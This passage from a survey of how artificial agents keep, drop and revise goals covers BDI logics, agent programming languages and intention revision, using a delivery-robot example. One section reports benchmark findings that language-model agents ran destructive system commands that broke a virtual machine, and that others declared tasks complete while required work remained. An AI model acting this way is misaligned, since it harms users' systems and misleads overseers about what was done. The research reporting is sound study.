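4. With the crisps from B collected, Milou returns to A. The main door is still closed and adequacy falls again. There is now no other errand to do first, so the second program reconsiders but keeps the intention, and Milou takes the corridor.

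Milou resumes its intention to visit room A because the visit is part of a larger plan to fetch both samples, which Milou never dropped. The delivery robot has no larger plan, and at 10:00 it believes its task is impossible, not just difficult. Parsons and colleagues also point out that the program that manages intentions can't recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offers a short cut, so without some addition it would also miss the reopening of the bridge. They ran the Milou example only in simulation and describe the work as a feasibility study.

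### Measuring commitment from outside

In all these experiments the researchers knew what the agent intended because they had programmed it. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes a way to look for evidence of an agent's intentions without access to its internal states. The method uses the agent's policy, which specifies what it would do in each state, and a Markov decision process that describes its surroundings.

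For a given state and a possible goal, let $P_\pi$ be the probability that the agent reaches the goal by following its policy $\pi$. Let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy that counts as a fair comparison. The *intention quotient* is

$$\rho=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}.$$

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to reach the goal and 0 if it does as little as possible. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba calls *agency*, measures how much difference the agent's choices could make. If agency is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence of intention.

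An agent counts as committed if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a high threshold whenever the goal is still open. The goal is open if $P_{\max}$ is above a small threshold $\delta$, so success is not too unlikely, and $P_{\min}$ is below $1-\delta$, so success is not already almost certain. These conditions correspond to the two exits from a persistent goal, but they are looser because the agent may also stop when success is merely very unlikely, or when it is almost certain without further effort.

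In a made-up example with the delivery robot, $P_{\min}$ is 0 throughout, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the bridge has a 5 per cent chance of reopening once it closes.

| Situation | $P_{\max}$ | $P_\pi$ | $\rho$ | Must $\rho$ be high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00: the robot sets out | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 10:00: the bridge closes and the robot gives up for good | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 11:00: the bridge reopens but the robot stays in the depot | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
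| 11:00: the bridge reopens and the robot sets out again | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Yes |

A robot that stayed in the depot after 11:00 could have satisfied Cohen and Levesque's definition, but it would not count as committed under this test if the record ended at noon with the delivery still possible. Over the whole morning, an agent that resumes its task does better on the test, but the results can't be used to identify the state that made it resume.

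The definition has a loophole. It requires the quotient to stay high from "some point" onward, but that point can be the last state. If the sample has reached the laboratory by then, the goal is no longer open and the condition holds automatically, even if the robot did nothing to help deliver it. An investigator would need to fix the starting point beforehand.

Cano Córdoba tests the quotient, though not this definition of commitment, on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, too low to reach a conclusion, partly because the road was slippery. Cano Córdoba then varied conditions such as how slippery the road was and the car's view of the pedestrian. Over 21 versions of the event, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, which met the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence of intention. A cautious driver scored 0.14,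 and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, with the test still inconclusive after 100 versions. Cano Córdoba had programmed the first car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, so the results were correct, but only on examples built for the test.

The method can't detect an agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80 and so appears to be speeding on purpose. The same problem arises with dropping rules. A robot that turned back because of a false notice that the bridge was closed would look uncommitted, although it had done what its rule required.

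### Stopping in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models and equipped with tools can also waste effort on impossible tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks by removing from solvable tasks the tools that every successful attempt had used. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94 per cent were impossible. Nine models had to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly went ahead 23.5 per cent of the time, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, did so 73.9 per cent of the time. This tests whether an agent adopts an impossible goal, which strong realism forbids, more than whether it drops a goal that has become impossible.

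Persisting can also do damage. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, asked agents using older models to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk far too small for it. When the ordinary menus didn't work, agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and stop too early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone, and 219 ended because it ran out of actions. The agents also often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. If they believed their reports, Cohen and Levesque's rule would permit them to stop, and the error would be in their beliefs.

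In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured agents' beliefs separately from their actions. They gave seven agents questions to answer using a search tool and up to eight actions. In some runs the tool had failed, and every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so the exchange never appeared in the agent's own conversation. The models whose judgements they recorded called the failed tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

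Even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents usually kept searching, stopping to answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew. The agents might have expected further searching to help, so Zhang and colleagues also asked them to estimate their chances of success. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

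Zhang and colleagues then tried a rule that an agent had to answer after five results in a row that it judged useless. The rule had at most a partial effect when it was written into the prompt, but it worked when the program running the model enforced it by removing every option except answering. Success with the failed tool then rose for every model, and the stopping point stayed the same when the researchers doubled the budget.

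Under this rule an agent gives up searching as a means but keeps its goal of answering the question. It doesn't have to believe that the tool will never recover, and in some runs the tool did recover after one to three failures. The threshold of five is therefore closer to a rule for reconsidering than to Cohen and Levesque's test of impossibility. In their logic, realism guarantees that an agent gives up a goal it believes is impossible. Most of these agents, however, rarely stopped searching even when they correctly judged it useless, until the surrounding program made them act on that judgement.

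## Dropping goals in agent programs and in intention revision

In programming languages for BDI agents, the interpreter that runs the agent's program has a built-in rule for dropping goals. When a plan gets stuck, the interpreter determines whether the agent tries another plan, waits, or gives up the goal.

### Plans that get stuck

A program in AgentSpeak, one of the best-known BDI languages, consists mainly of plan rules. Each rule has an event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a series of steps. If someone asks the delivery robot to deliver a sample, it looks for a delivery rule whose condition it believes to be true and adds the steps to its intentions. Some steps are subgoals with their own rules. A goal in this language is little more than the name of a task, and the program doesn't specify what counts as success.

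An AgentSpeak agent can drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, consider this too weak a commitment, because the obstacle may be temporary or there may be another way to reach the goal. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that the soda has sold out, but the shop still has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on quenching her thirst. An agent written in CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), an earlier language that retries failed goals, might wait in the shop indefinitely for more soda. The thirsty agent should instead give up on the soda, keep the goal of quenching her thirst, and buy the water.

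### Success and failure conditions

Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, extends CAN to get this case right. A programmer writes a goal as

$$\mathrm{Goal}(s,\,!e,\,f),$$

where $s$ is the success condition, $!e$ is the task the agent performs to bring it about, and $f$ is the failure condition. The interpreter then works as follows.

1. The agent adopts the goal only if it believes neither $s$ nor $f$ and has some plan for the task.
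2. If its current plan gets stuck, it tries another plan whose condition it believes. If a plan finishes and $s$ is still not true, it starts again with the full set of plans.
3. If it comes to believe $s$, it ends the goal as a success, even if $s$ came true by luck.
4. If it comes to believe $f$, it ends the goal as a failure.
5. If no plan applies, the goal is blocked. The agent then looks for another way to achieve the larger goal that this one serves, and if there isn't one, it waits.

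The fifth step lets the thirsty agent get water. Buying soda is blocked, but she has another plan for quenching her thirst, so she drops the goal of buying soda so that she can quench her thirst. If the shop had sold nothing else, she would have waited. A task without success and failure conditions is easier to drop, because the agent can drop it simply because it is blocked.

Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no active goal whose success or failure condition it believes, it will have no such goal after any execution cycle. They call such an agent single-minded, but the programmer chooses the failure condition, which need not be that the goal is impossible. If the condition never comes true, the agent is blindly committed to its top-level goals. With the condition "the laboratory has cancelled the test", the robot can drop a delivery it could still make.

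Sardina and Padgham also prove that an agent drops a goal only for one of four reasons: it believes the goal's success or failure condition is true; a larger goal has ended, which ends this one too; this goal is blocked and a larger one has an alternative; or the goal was part of a larger task to be planned in advance and no complete plan exists. These reasons don't cover every kind of futility. If a plan can always run but never works, the agent will repeat it forever, much as the language-model agents kept querying a broken search tool. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this and rely on programmers to write conditions that are good evidence that a plan will succeed.

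### Goals that disappear and return

In GOAL, a language that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent stores its beliefs and goals separately, both as ordinary logical statements. An agent can't have a goal that it believes it has already achieved, and each goal must be consistent in itself, but two goals can conflict. For example, an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, because it might achieve them at different times.

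By default, a GOAL agent is blindly committed. If $\mathrm{G}(p)$ means that $p$ is a goal and $\mathrm{B}(p)$ that the agent believes $p$, then for every action $a$ except dropping a goal,

$$\{\mathrm{G}(p)\}\;a\;\{\mathrm{B}(p)\vee\mathrm{G}(p)\}.$$

If $p$ is a goal before the action, afterwards the agent either believes $p$ or still has the goal. The programmer can override this rule with $\mathrm{drop}(p)$, which removes every goal that implies $p$, and can add goals with $\mathrm{adopt}(p)$.

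Part of a goal can disappear and come back. Suppose an agent has the single goal "$p$ and $q$". It then also has $p$ and $q$ as separate goals, because an agent has every goal implied by one of its goals, except those it believes it has already achieved. When the agent comes to believe $p$, it loses the goal $p$ but keeps the goal "$p$ and $q$". If it later stops believing $p$, it has $p$ as a goal again.

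One of de Boer and colleagues' programs is a shopping agent whose goal is to have bought both Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's book on intention. Once the agent believes it has bought Dennett's book, it stops trying to buy it. If the shop then cancelled the order and the agent learned of this, buying the book would become a goal again. In the formal definition, however, an action that changes the agent's beliefs can delete goals but not add them, so a programmer implementing the language must ensure that the interpreter recomputes the implied goals when beliefs change.

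De Boer and colleagues compare this to a maintenance goal, though it lasts only as long as the larger goal. If the agent had started with a separate goal for each book, it would have deleted the first after buying the Dennett, and the cancelled order would not have brought it back. The combined goal would also have stayed deleted if the order had been cancelled after the agent bought both books. The mechanism also responds only when the agent stops believing that it has achieved part of a goal. The robot at 11:00 stops believing that a goal is impossible, and GOAL has no built-in test for that.

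### The bridge in two languages

The delivery robot's program could look like this in CANPLAN2, with simplified notation:

```
goal:        Goal(at_lab, !deliver, closed_for_good)

plan:        !deliver : bridge_open
                 <- drive_to_bridge; cross; hand_over

optional:    lab_wants_it and not at_lab and not closed_for_good
                 => Goal(at_lab, !deliver, closed_for_good)
```

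The optional line is a *motivation rule*, which makes the agent adopt a goal whenever it believes that certain conditions hold. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a robot adopts the goal of cleaning a room when it believes that it isn't busy and that the room is dirty.

In GOAL, the program could be:

```
goal:        at_lab

action:      G(at_lab) and B(bridge_open)  ->  do(take_sample_across)

optional:    B(closed_for_good)  ->  do(drop(at_lab))
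```

Suppose the robot updates its beliefs as soon as news about the bridge comes out. It believes `closed_for_good` from 10:00 to 11:00, and `bridge_open` again once the bridge has reopened.

| Program | 10:00: the bridge has closed for good | 11:00: the bridge will reopen |
|---|---|---|
| CANPLAN2 without the motivation rule | The goal fails and the robot drops it | The robot has no goal and stays in the depot |
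| CANPLAN2 with the motivation rule | The goal fails and the robot drops it | The robot adopts the goal again and sets out once the bridge opens |
| CANPLAN2 with a failure condition that never comes true | The goal is blocked and the robot waits | The robot still has the goal and sets out once the bridge opens |
| GOAL without the drop rule | The robot keeps the goal but has no action to take | The robot still has the goal and crosses once the bridge opens |
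| GOAL with the drop rule | The robot drops the goal | The robot has no goal and stays in the depot |

Two of the programs that recover at 11:00 never dropped the goal. To keep its goal, Rao and Georgeff's blind robot has to reject the news that the bridge has closed, but a robot running either of these programs doesn't. Neither language requires the agent to believe that a goal is feasible, so the robot can believe at 10:00 that the bridge has closed for good and still have the delivery as a goal. It doesn't drive to the river, because both programs require an open bridge before it sets out.

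This is no longer a goal in the sense used by Cohen and Levesque or by Rao and Georgeff. Goals in GOAL can be impossible to achieve and can conflict with each other, so they behave much like desires. The practical drawback is that unachievable goals can accumulate. If the bridge never reopens, the robot keeps the goal forever, and after a few years it could have a long list of such goals to check.

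The CANPLAN2 program with the motivation rule drops the goal, so between 10:00 and 11:00 the robot has only the rule and the belief that the laboratory wants the sample. If the laboratory cancels the test at 10:30, the robot stops believing `lab_wants_it` and doesn't adopt the goal again at 11:00, whereas both of the waiting programs would deliver a sample that nobody wanted. A GOAL programmer could get the same result with a rule that adopts the delivery goal under the same conditions.

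The motivation rule also has to test for the closure with `not closed_for_good`. Otherwise, the robot would keep adopting the goal and failing at it for the whole hour. The programmer has to anticipate both what makes the delivery worth doing and what rules it out, because neither language supplies these conditions automatically.

### Suspending and aborting

Sardina and Padgham point out that their language doesn't support suspending a goal. When a test in a plan fails, the plan fails, although sometimes the agent should wait until the condition becomes true. James Harland and colleagues have since specified a fuller life cycle for goals, in which an agent can suspend, resume and abort them.

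An agent that *aborts* a goal gives it up, but may still have to clean up. For example, a robot that aborts a delivery halfway is still carrying a sample that belongs in a refrigerator. An agent that *suspends* a goal stops working on it but keeps a record of it, and can *resume* it later. It may have to do extra work before continuing from the next step. If the robot had put the sample back in the refrigerator, it would have to fetch it again.

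If the robot learned at 10:00 that the bridge would be closed for an hour, it should suspend the delivery. But it believes the bridge has closed for good, which looks like a reason to abort. A designer who wants the robot to recover from false notices could have it suspend even apparently hopeless goals, though it would then keep more of them. The designer would also need to choose what makes the robot reconsider a suspended goal, such as any news about the bridge.

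### Intentions that no longer fit together

None of these rules helps the courier who has time for only two of her three errands, because no single errand has failed. She needs a rule for choosing among them.

Theories of intention revision are meant to provide one. Most draw on theories of belief revision, which specify how to accept information that contradicts existing beliefs while changing as little else as possible. Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge presented an early theory of this kind in 2007. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020), it represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately, includes a module for practical reasoning, and revises intentions together with beliefs. In *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012) call the approach very algorithmic,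 meaning that it gives a procedure more than a standard for judging the result. They also object that its step for removing intentions doesn't seem to cover intentions that conflict with each other, which is the courier's problem.

### Assumed preconditions

Van Zee and colleagues treat an intention as an action paired with a time, such as buying food at time 0. Their theory separates two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* don't depend on what the agent intends, and include beliefs about which actions are possible. *Weak beliefs* follow from the agent's strong beliefs combined with its intentions. If their household robot, Bobby, intends to buy food in the morning, it weakly believes that it will have food by the afternoon, so it can plan to cook. It should lose that belief if it drops the intention.

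The separation also handles the Little Nell problem. Dudley's belief that Nell will live is weak, so a planner that uses only strong beliefs would not cancel the rescue because of it.

An agent believes its actions will have their intended effects, but it only has to *assume* their preconditions, the conditions that make the actions possible. Bobby can intend to buy food without believing it has enough money, as long as it doesn't believe it has too little. This matches Bratman's tolerance of doubt, so the delivery robot can keep its intention when it hears about high winds at 9:30.

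Checking each precondition separately isn't enough, because Bobby may be able to afford food and be able to afford cleaning equipment but not be able to afford both. The theory therefore gives whole sequences of actions their own preconditions. An agent's beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if its strong beliefs don't rule out a future in which it can perform all its intended actions at their intended times. Other actions can fill the gaps between them. Suppose that an agent can perform only two actions, $a$ and $b$, and intends to do $a$ at time 1 and $b$ at time 3. It could do either action at time 2, so the agent is coherent if its strong beliefs don't contradict

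$$\Diamond_0\big(\mathrm{pre}(a,a,b)_1\vee\mathrm{pre}(a,b,b)_1\big).$$

Here $\Diamond_0$ means "in at least one future open at time 0", and $\mathrm{pre}(a,a,b)_1$ is the precondition for doing $a$, $a$ and $b$ in turn from time 1.

In an example from van Zee and colleagues, filling the gaps between intended actions has an unwelcome result. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and is asked to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. It can't afford both unless it robs a bank at time 1. If robbery is among its possible actions, the two intentions are coherent, and Bobby comes to believe that it will rob a bank, although it never intended to. The suggested remedy is either to give Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank or to remove robbery from its possible actions. Either works, but the first represents a preference as a belief. Strong beliefs are supposed to be about what is inevitable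 whatever the agent does, and Bobby could rob a bank.

### Beliefs first, then intentions

When new information arrives, the agent first revises its strong beliefs without considering its intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, because when a belief and an intention conflict, the agent must drop the intention.

The agent then revises its intentions, possibly adding a new one. Van Zee and colleagues require five things of the result:

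- It must be coherent with the revised beliefs.
- It must include the new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even if every old intention has to go.
- If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent must keep them all.
- The agent must not add anything else.
- The agent must not drop more than it has to, so putting back any dropped intention would make the set incoherent.

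Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 1, and believes it can afford both. It then learns that it can afford either one but not both. It can't coherently keep both intentions and doesn't need to drop both, so it must keep exactly one. The five requirements don't determine which. Similarly, the courier may drop any one of her three errands.

The main theorem shows that every revision method meeting both these requirements and the standard ones for belief revision is equivalent to a ranking of possible situations by plausibility and a function for selecting intentions. The agent bases its beliefs on the most plausible situations compatible with the new information, and the function then selects a set of intentions coherent with those beliefs. Conversely, any suitable ranking and selection function give a method that meets the requirements. The theorem covers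 times only up to a fixed limit, because a single formula can't generally describe an agent's beliefs about an endless future.

The theorem is more informative about beliefs than about intentions, because its conditions on the selection function restate the same five requirements and don't narrow down which intentions to keep. Van Zee and colleagues give one specific method, which keeps the new intention if possible and then goes through the old ones in order of time, keeping each that still fits. Under this method, Bobby would buy the food. The method is easy to compute, but the earliest errand is not always the most important, and the courier would give up her last errand even if it was the only urgent one.

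The delivery robot loses its intention to cross the bridge at 10:00 because its strong beliefs now rule out the crossing. At 11:00 the crossing is possible again, but under the fourth requirement the agent can add only newly supplied intentions. Something outside the theory, such as a planner or a person, has to supply the delivery intention again.

The same lack of memory can make the result depend on the order in which the agent handles events. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and decides to see a film at the time planned for the meal. If it handles the news and the new plan together, it keeps the dentist and replaces the meal with the film. If it handles the news first, it may drop the dentist to keep the meal. When it then adds the film, it drops the meal too, leaving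 only the film. It could now go to the dentist, but it has no rule for restoring the intention it dropped.

### Which intention should go

John Grant and colleagues proposed a finer standard in 2010. As Shapiro and colleagues summarise it, each desire has a value and each action a cost, and the agent looks for a revised set with the greatest total value after costs, while keeping as much of the old set as possible. If the courier's errands cost the same and are worth 10, 6 and 5, she drops the one worth 5.

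Shapiro and colleagues compare sets of intentions by the circumstances in which each set would succeed. They avoid numerical values because BDI languages generally don't include them. One set is better than another if it succeeds in all the same circumstances and some more. Among the best sets, the agent chooses the largest. If any of its intentions has a chance of success, it must keep at least one.

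In their example, an agent has \$1,700 and intends to buy a Sony laptop and a printer. The laptop could cost up to \$1,700 and the printer costs between \$300 and \$500, so the agent may not be able to afford both. If it can only drop intentions, it must drop one of them, and either choice is acceptable. Van Zee and colleagues' theory would let it keep both, because its beliefs don't rule out prices low enough to buy both.

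Putting robustness first can make an agent give up far too much. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if some of the agent's intentions are certain to succeed, any revised set must also be certain to succeed. Suppose that at 9:30 the delivery robot also has an errand that it is sure to complete on its own side of the river. If it revised its intentions then, it would have to drop the delivery because high winds might close the bridge, even though the two errands don't compete for anything. If the delivery were its only errand, the robot would keep it. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering can give counterintuitive results and say a designer could put the number of intentions first. The robot would then keep both errands, but the shopper would also keep both purchases and might run out of money.

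### Changing an intention instead of dropping it

The shopper would do better to buy a cheaper laptop. Shapiro and colleagues therefore let an agent replace the plan for a goal or subgoal that it is already working on. The agent still prefers robust sets first and large sets second, and among those it prefers the set that changes its plans least.

| Way of getting a laptop | Highest price of the laptop | Highest total with the printer |
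|---|---|---|
| Buy a Sony | \$1,700 | \$2,200 |
| Buy a Lenovo | \$1,000 | \$1,500 |
| Buy a laptop on the web | \$800 | \$1,300 |

With \$1,700, the agent switches to the Lenovo, which is a smaller change than ordering on the web because it can keep its plan of going to a shop. With only \$1,400, it has to drop that plan too and order on the web. In both cases it keeps the goals of getting a laptop and getting a printer, whereas a method that could only delete intentions would have lost one of them. Shapiro and colleagues specify which revisions are acceptable but leave an efficient program for finding them to later work.

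In *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*, Ortiz and Hunsberger store the parts of an intention separately, which allows smaller changes. In their example, Adam intends to get a car for a trip by renting one, and has chosen which car to rent, but then decides to borrow one instead. If the program deleted the intention to rent and added one to borrow, it would lose the information that both were ways of getting a car for the trip, unless someone entered it again. In their system, the intention has a label that lets the program change the means without changing the end.

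When a new intention conflicts with an old one, the program keeps as much of the old one as it can. It gives priority first to the plan's structure, including its actions and their times, then to conditions such as the object being a car, and last to the choice of a particular object. Suppose Adam had planned to rent Car39 so that his children could move furniture, but now chooses it for his trip instead. He should drop only the choice of Car39 for the move and still intend to rent a car for it.

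If there were a ferry, the delivery robot could replace "by the bridge" with "by the ferry" at 10:00 and keep the rest of its intention. But there is only one bridge and no other way to get the sample across, so a revision consistent with its beliefs has to remove the delivery itself.

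## What becomes of the desire

When the bridge closes at 10:00, every rule that respects the robot's beliefs takes away its intention to make the delivery. A person in the same position would often go on wanting to make it. The argument that an artificial agent can do the same is short:

1. An agent must not intend what it believes will never happen.
2. An agent may desire what it believes will never happen.
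3. So a new belief can end an agent's intention and leave its desire as it was.

We call the conclusion the *separation claim*. Goal-dropping rules support only the premise about intentions. The premise about desires requires a state that isn't subject to the feasibility test, and Cohen and Levesque's logic has no operator for such a state. Other logics have an operator called "desire", but it often represents only desires that have already been filtered by the agent's beliefs.

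The premises also establish only that the desire *can* survive. Both would still hold if the robot lost its desire at 10:30 for no reason. To recover at 11:00, the robot needs somewhere to store desires, a rule that keeps them there, and a procedure that goes back to them when its beliefs change. Herzig and Lorini raise the need to go back to desires when they explain why desires can't simply drive action: the world changes, and the agent has to ask whether there is a new opportunity to satisfy a desire. In their amended logic, an agent keeps an achievement goal through any event that its chosen futures allowed for, and revises its goals only after an event that those futures excluded. The robot's chosen futures excluded both the closure and the reopening, but the logic doesn't determine what the robot should choose after either.

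### Adding a wish

One early proposal added a WISH operator to Cohen and Levesque's logic to represent an agent's interests, along with a predicate for commitment to an action and a weak notion of a plan. The operator's rules determine how much this helps. If WISH worked like GOAL, with a single set of worlds, an agent with conflicting wishes would again wish for everything.

A designer can allow conflicting wishes by giving each wish its own set of worlds. Let $W_1,\dots,W_k$ be non-empty sets of worlds, and let $\mathrm{WISH}(p)$ be true if $p$ holds throughout at least one of them. Someone can then wish to stay in tonight and wish to go out, without wishing to do both. If these sets don't have to overlap with $B$, the set of worlds compatible with the robot's beliefs, the robot can still wish for the delivery at 10:00 while believing that the sample will never arrive.

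The wish also has to lead back to a goal. The obvious rule is that an agent adopts every wish it doesn't believe hopeless:

$$\mathrm{WISH}(\Diamond p)\wedge\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p)\to\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p).$$

This rule would restore the delivery at 11:00, but it could also give an agent inconsistent goals. Someone might wish to spend the rest of her life in Lisbon and also wish to spend it in Oslo. If she believes that either is possible, the rule would make both wishes goals. The agent therefore needs a way to choose among its wishes.

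### Desires as default rules

Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, treats a desire as a default, a rule whose conclusion the agent accepts unless something overrides it. He distinguishes *wishes*, which can conflict with each other or with the facts, from *wants*, the wishes that remain as practical goals. For example, a wish for a long vacation doesn't become a want if the person can't get time off work.

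An agent in this logic has fixed beliefs, belief defaults and desire defaults. In a simplified version of the bridge example, the robot has one default of each kind:

$$\text{notice}\xrightarrow{\;B\;}\neg\text{delivered},\qquad\top\xrightarrow{\;D\;}\text{delivered}.$$

The belief default means that if there is a notice of permanent closure, the sample will normally never arrive. The symbol $\top$ stands for a condition that always holds, so the robot would like the sample delivered whatever happens. The agent draws conclusions by applying defaults whose conditions are true and whose conclusions are consistent with the rest. It can't apply a desire default if the belief defaults that apply at that point imply the opposite. Thomason's example is a hiker who thinks it will rain and that the rain will make him wet, but would like to stay dry. He should conclude that he will get wet, because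 concluding that he will stay dry would be wishful thinking.

At 10:00 the robot reads the notice and can't apply its desire default, but it keeps the default among its rules. At 11:00 it removes the notice from its beliefs, so the default applies again and the delivery becomes a want again. Because the wish is a premise in the robot's reasoning and the want is a conclusion, the change of belief removes only the want, and the robot needs no special rule for recovering lost goals.

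Putting beliefs first doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose the robot would like the sample delivered, believes that the sample can arrive only if the bridge is open, and has no information about the bridge. No belief conflicts with the wish, so the robot could conclude that the bridge must be open. Thomason gives a similar example about a customer who would like decaf coffee and infers that the café has some. He solves the problem by adding plans to the logic and accepting a plan only if its goals follow from the agent's beliefs and the plan's steps alone. The robot's plan to drive to the river fails this test because it delivers the sample only if the bridge is open, and the robot's beliefs don't establish that it is.

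The drawback is that an agent with little information may not find any acceptable plan. When the robot hears about high winds at 9:30, it can keep its plan only if it assumes by default that the bridge is open and the forecast doesn't override that assumption. The logic also can't express a standing desire, such as a wish that the battery never run out, and it doesn't settle conflicts between wishes. For example, it allows the wet hiker either to walk two extra hours to get dry clothes from home or to stay wet.

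### A ranked list

In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) settle conflicts between goals by ranking them. Their agent has a list of *prioritized goals*, which they also call desires. These can be inconsistent with each other, and the agent may know that some are impossible. Its intentions are the goals it currently chooses from the list.

Let $G_0,G_1,\dots$ be the sets of futures that satisfy each goal on the list, with the most important first, and let $K$ be the set of futures compatible with what the agent knows. The agent starts with $C=K$ and works down the list:

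$$C\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}C\cap G_i&\text{if this set is not empty,}\\ C&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent skips any goal that is impossible or that conflicts with the goals it has already chosen. A skipped goal becomes inactive but stays on the list, and the agent goes through the whole list again after every event.

In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with either of the other two goals. At first she intends to be always rich and always happy, and the PhD goal is inactive. When she goes bankrupt, always being rich becomes impossible, so she intends to get the PhD instead. The happiness goal then becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD, which has higher priority.

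She has stopped intending to be happy even though happiness is still possible. Khan and Lespérance accept that their agent is less committed than Bratman's, since it changes its intentions whenever it can do better by its ranking of goals. The same flexibility helps the courier who has time for only two of her three errands. She would choose the two most important and take up the third if a customer cancelled one of them.

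The bridge example is harder to handle in this logic because the agent has knowledge instead of beliefs, and knowledge is always true. If the robot *knew* at 10:00 that the sample would never arrive, the news at 11:00 would have to be false. Khan and Lespérance expect much of their framework to work for beliefs too, but leave this to future work. If it does, the robot would skip the delivery at 10:00 and choose it again at 11:00.

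The agent in Shapiro and Brewka's earlier framework already recovers in this way because it can revise its beliefs, although its list contains other people's requests. Shapiro and Brewka also sketch an extension for an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded. A robot that thought it had delivered the sample would take up the request again if it discovered that it had left the sample at the wrong building.

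Khan and Lespérance object that Shapiro and Brewka allow ties in priority. If two tied requests conflict, the agent may switch from one to the other after an unrelated event. It could abandon a delivery halfway for one that is no more important. Khan and Lespérance prevent this by requiring a strict ranking, but a designer then has to rank goals that may be equally important.

### Belief tests on the way to an intention

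*The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) describes a series of stages through which a desire becomes an intention. Different beliefs matter at each stage.

| Stage | Beliefs that matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something has happened that triggers the goal, or a condition for having it is met | An active goal, which is a desire |
| Evaluation | The goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible | A goal the agent could pursue |
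| Deliberation | How much the goal costs, what it conflicts with, and how valuable and urgent it is | A chosen goal, which the agent needs in order to intend something for the future |
| Checking | Whether the agent has the skills, the right conditions and a means | A goal the agent can act on now |

At the evaluation stage, a goal passes unless the agent has one of the beliefs listed. The robot's doubt at 9:30 therefore doesn't stop it, which is consistent with Bratman's asymmetry thesis. At 10:00 the robot believes the delivery is impossible, so the delivery fails evaluation but remains an active goal. At 11:00 the robot no longer has that belief, so the delivery can pass.

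This model also shows that the premise about desires needs a qualification, because a desire can be exempt from the test of feasibility and still depend on beliefs about why its object is worth having. Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that an agent can't activate or maintain any goal, including a desire, without beliefs to support it. Someone who wants to see a film because she thinks a friend directed it may stop wanting to when she learns that he didn't. Similarly, the robot may want to deliver the sample only while it believes that the laboratory needs it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi note that emotions may also activate goals, in which case some desires may need less support from beliefs than their postulate suggests.

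A second qualification is that an intention doesn't have to originate in a desire, as *Intentions in the Light of Goals* argues. A robot might intend to make a delivery only because the laboratory ordered it to. If the bridge closed, the robot would lose its intention and have no desire left over. The order should survive instead, as it does on Shapiro and Brewka's list. The separation claim therefore applies directly only to intentions that began as desires, although a designer can extend it to other sources of intentions.

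### When a desire outranks a belief

Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced the BOID architecture in 2001. It adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires, and represents each as a set of rules. The designer ranks the sets. The agent starts with what it has observed and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict what it has already concluded. An agent whose desires rank above its obligations is called selfish, and one with the reverse ranking is called social.

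If beliefs rank highest in BOID, the robot avoids wishful thinking and behaves much as it does in Thomason's logic. It accepts at 10:00 that the sample will never arrive, but keeps its desire rule and can apply it again at 11:00. BOID can also represent wishful thinking by ranking desires above beliefs. The robot then concludes first that the sample will arrive, and can't accept what the notice implies.

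Like Rao and Georgeff's blind robot, a wishful robot would reject the bad news. But the blind robot rejects it to protect an intention, and would have believed the news if it had never formed one. The wishful robot would reject it merely because it wanted the sample to arrive.

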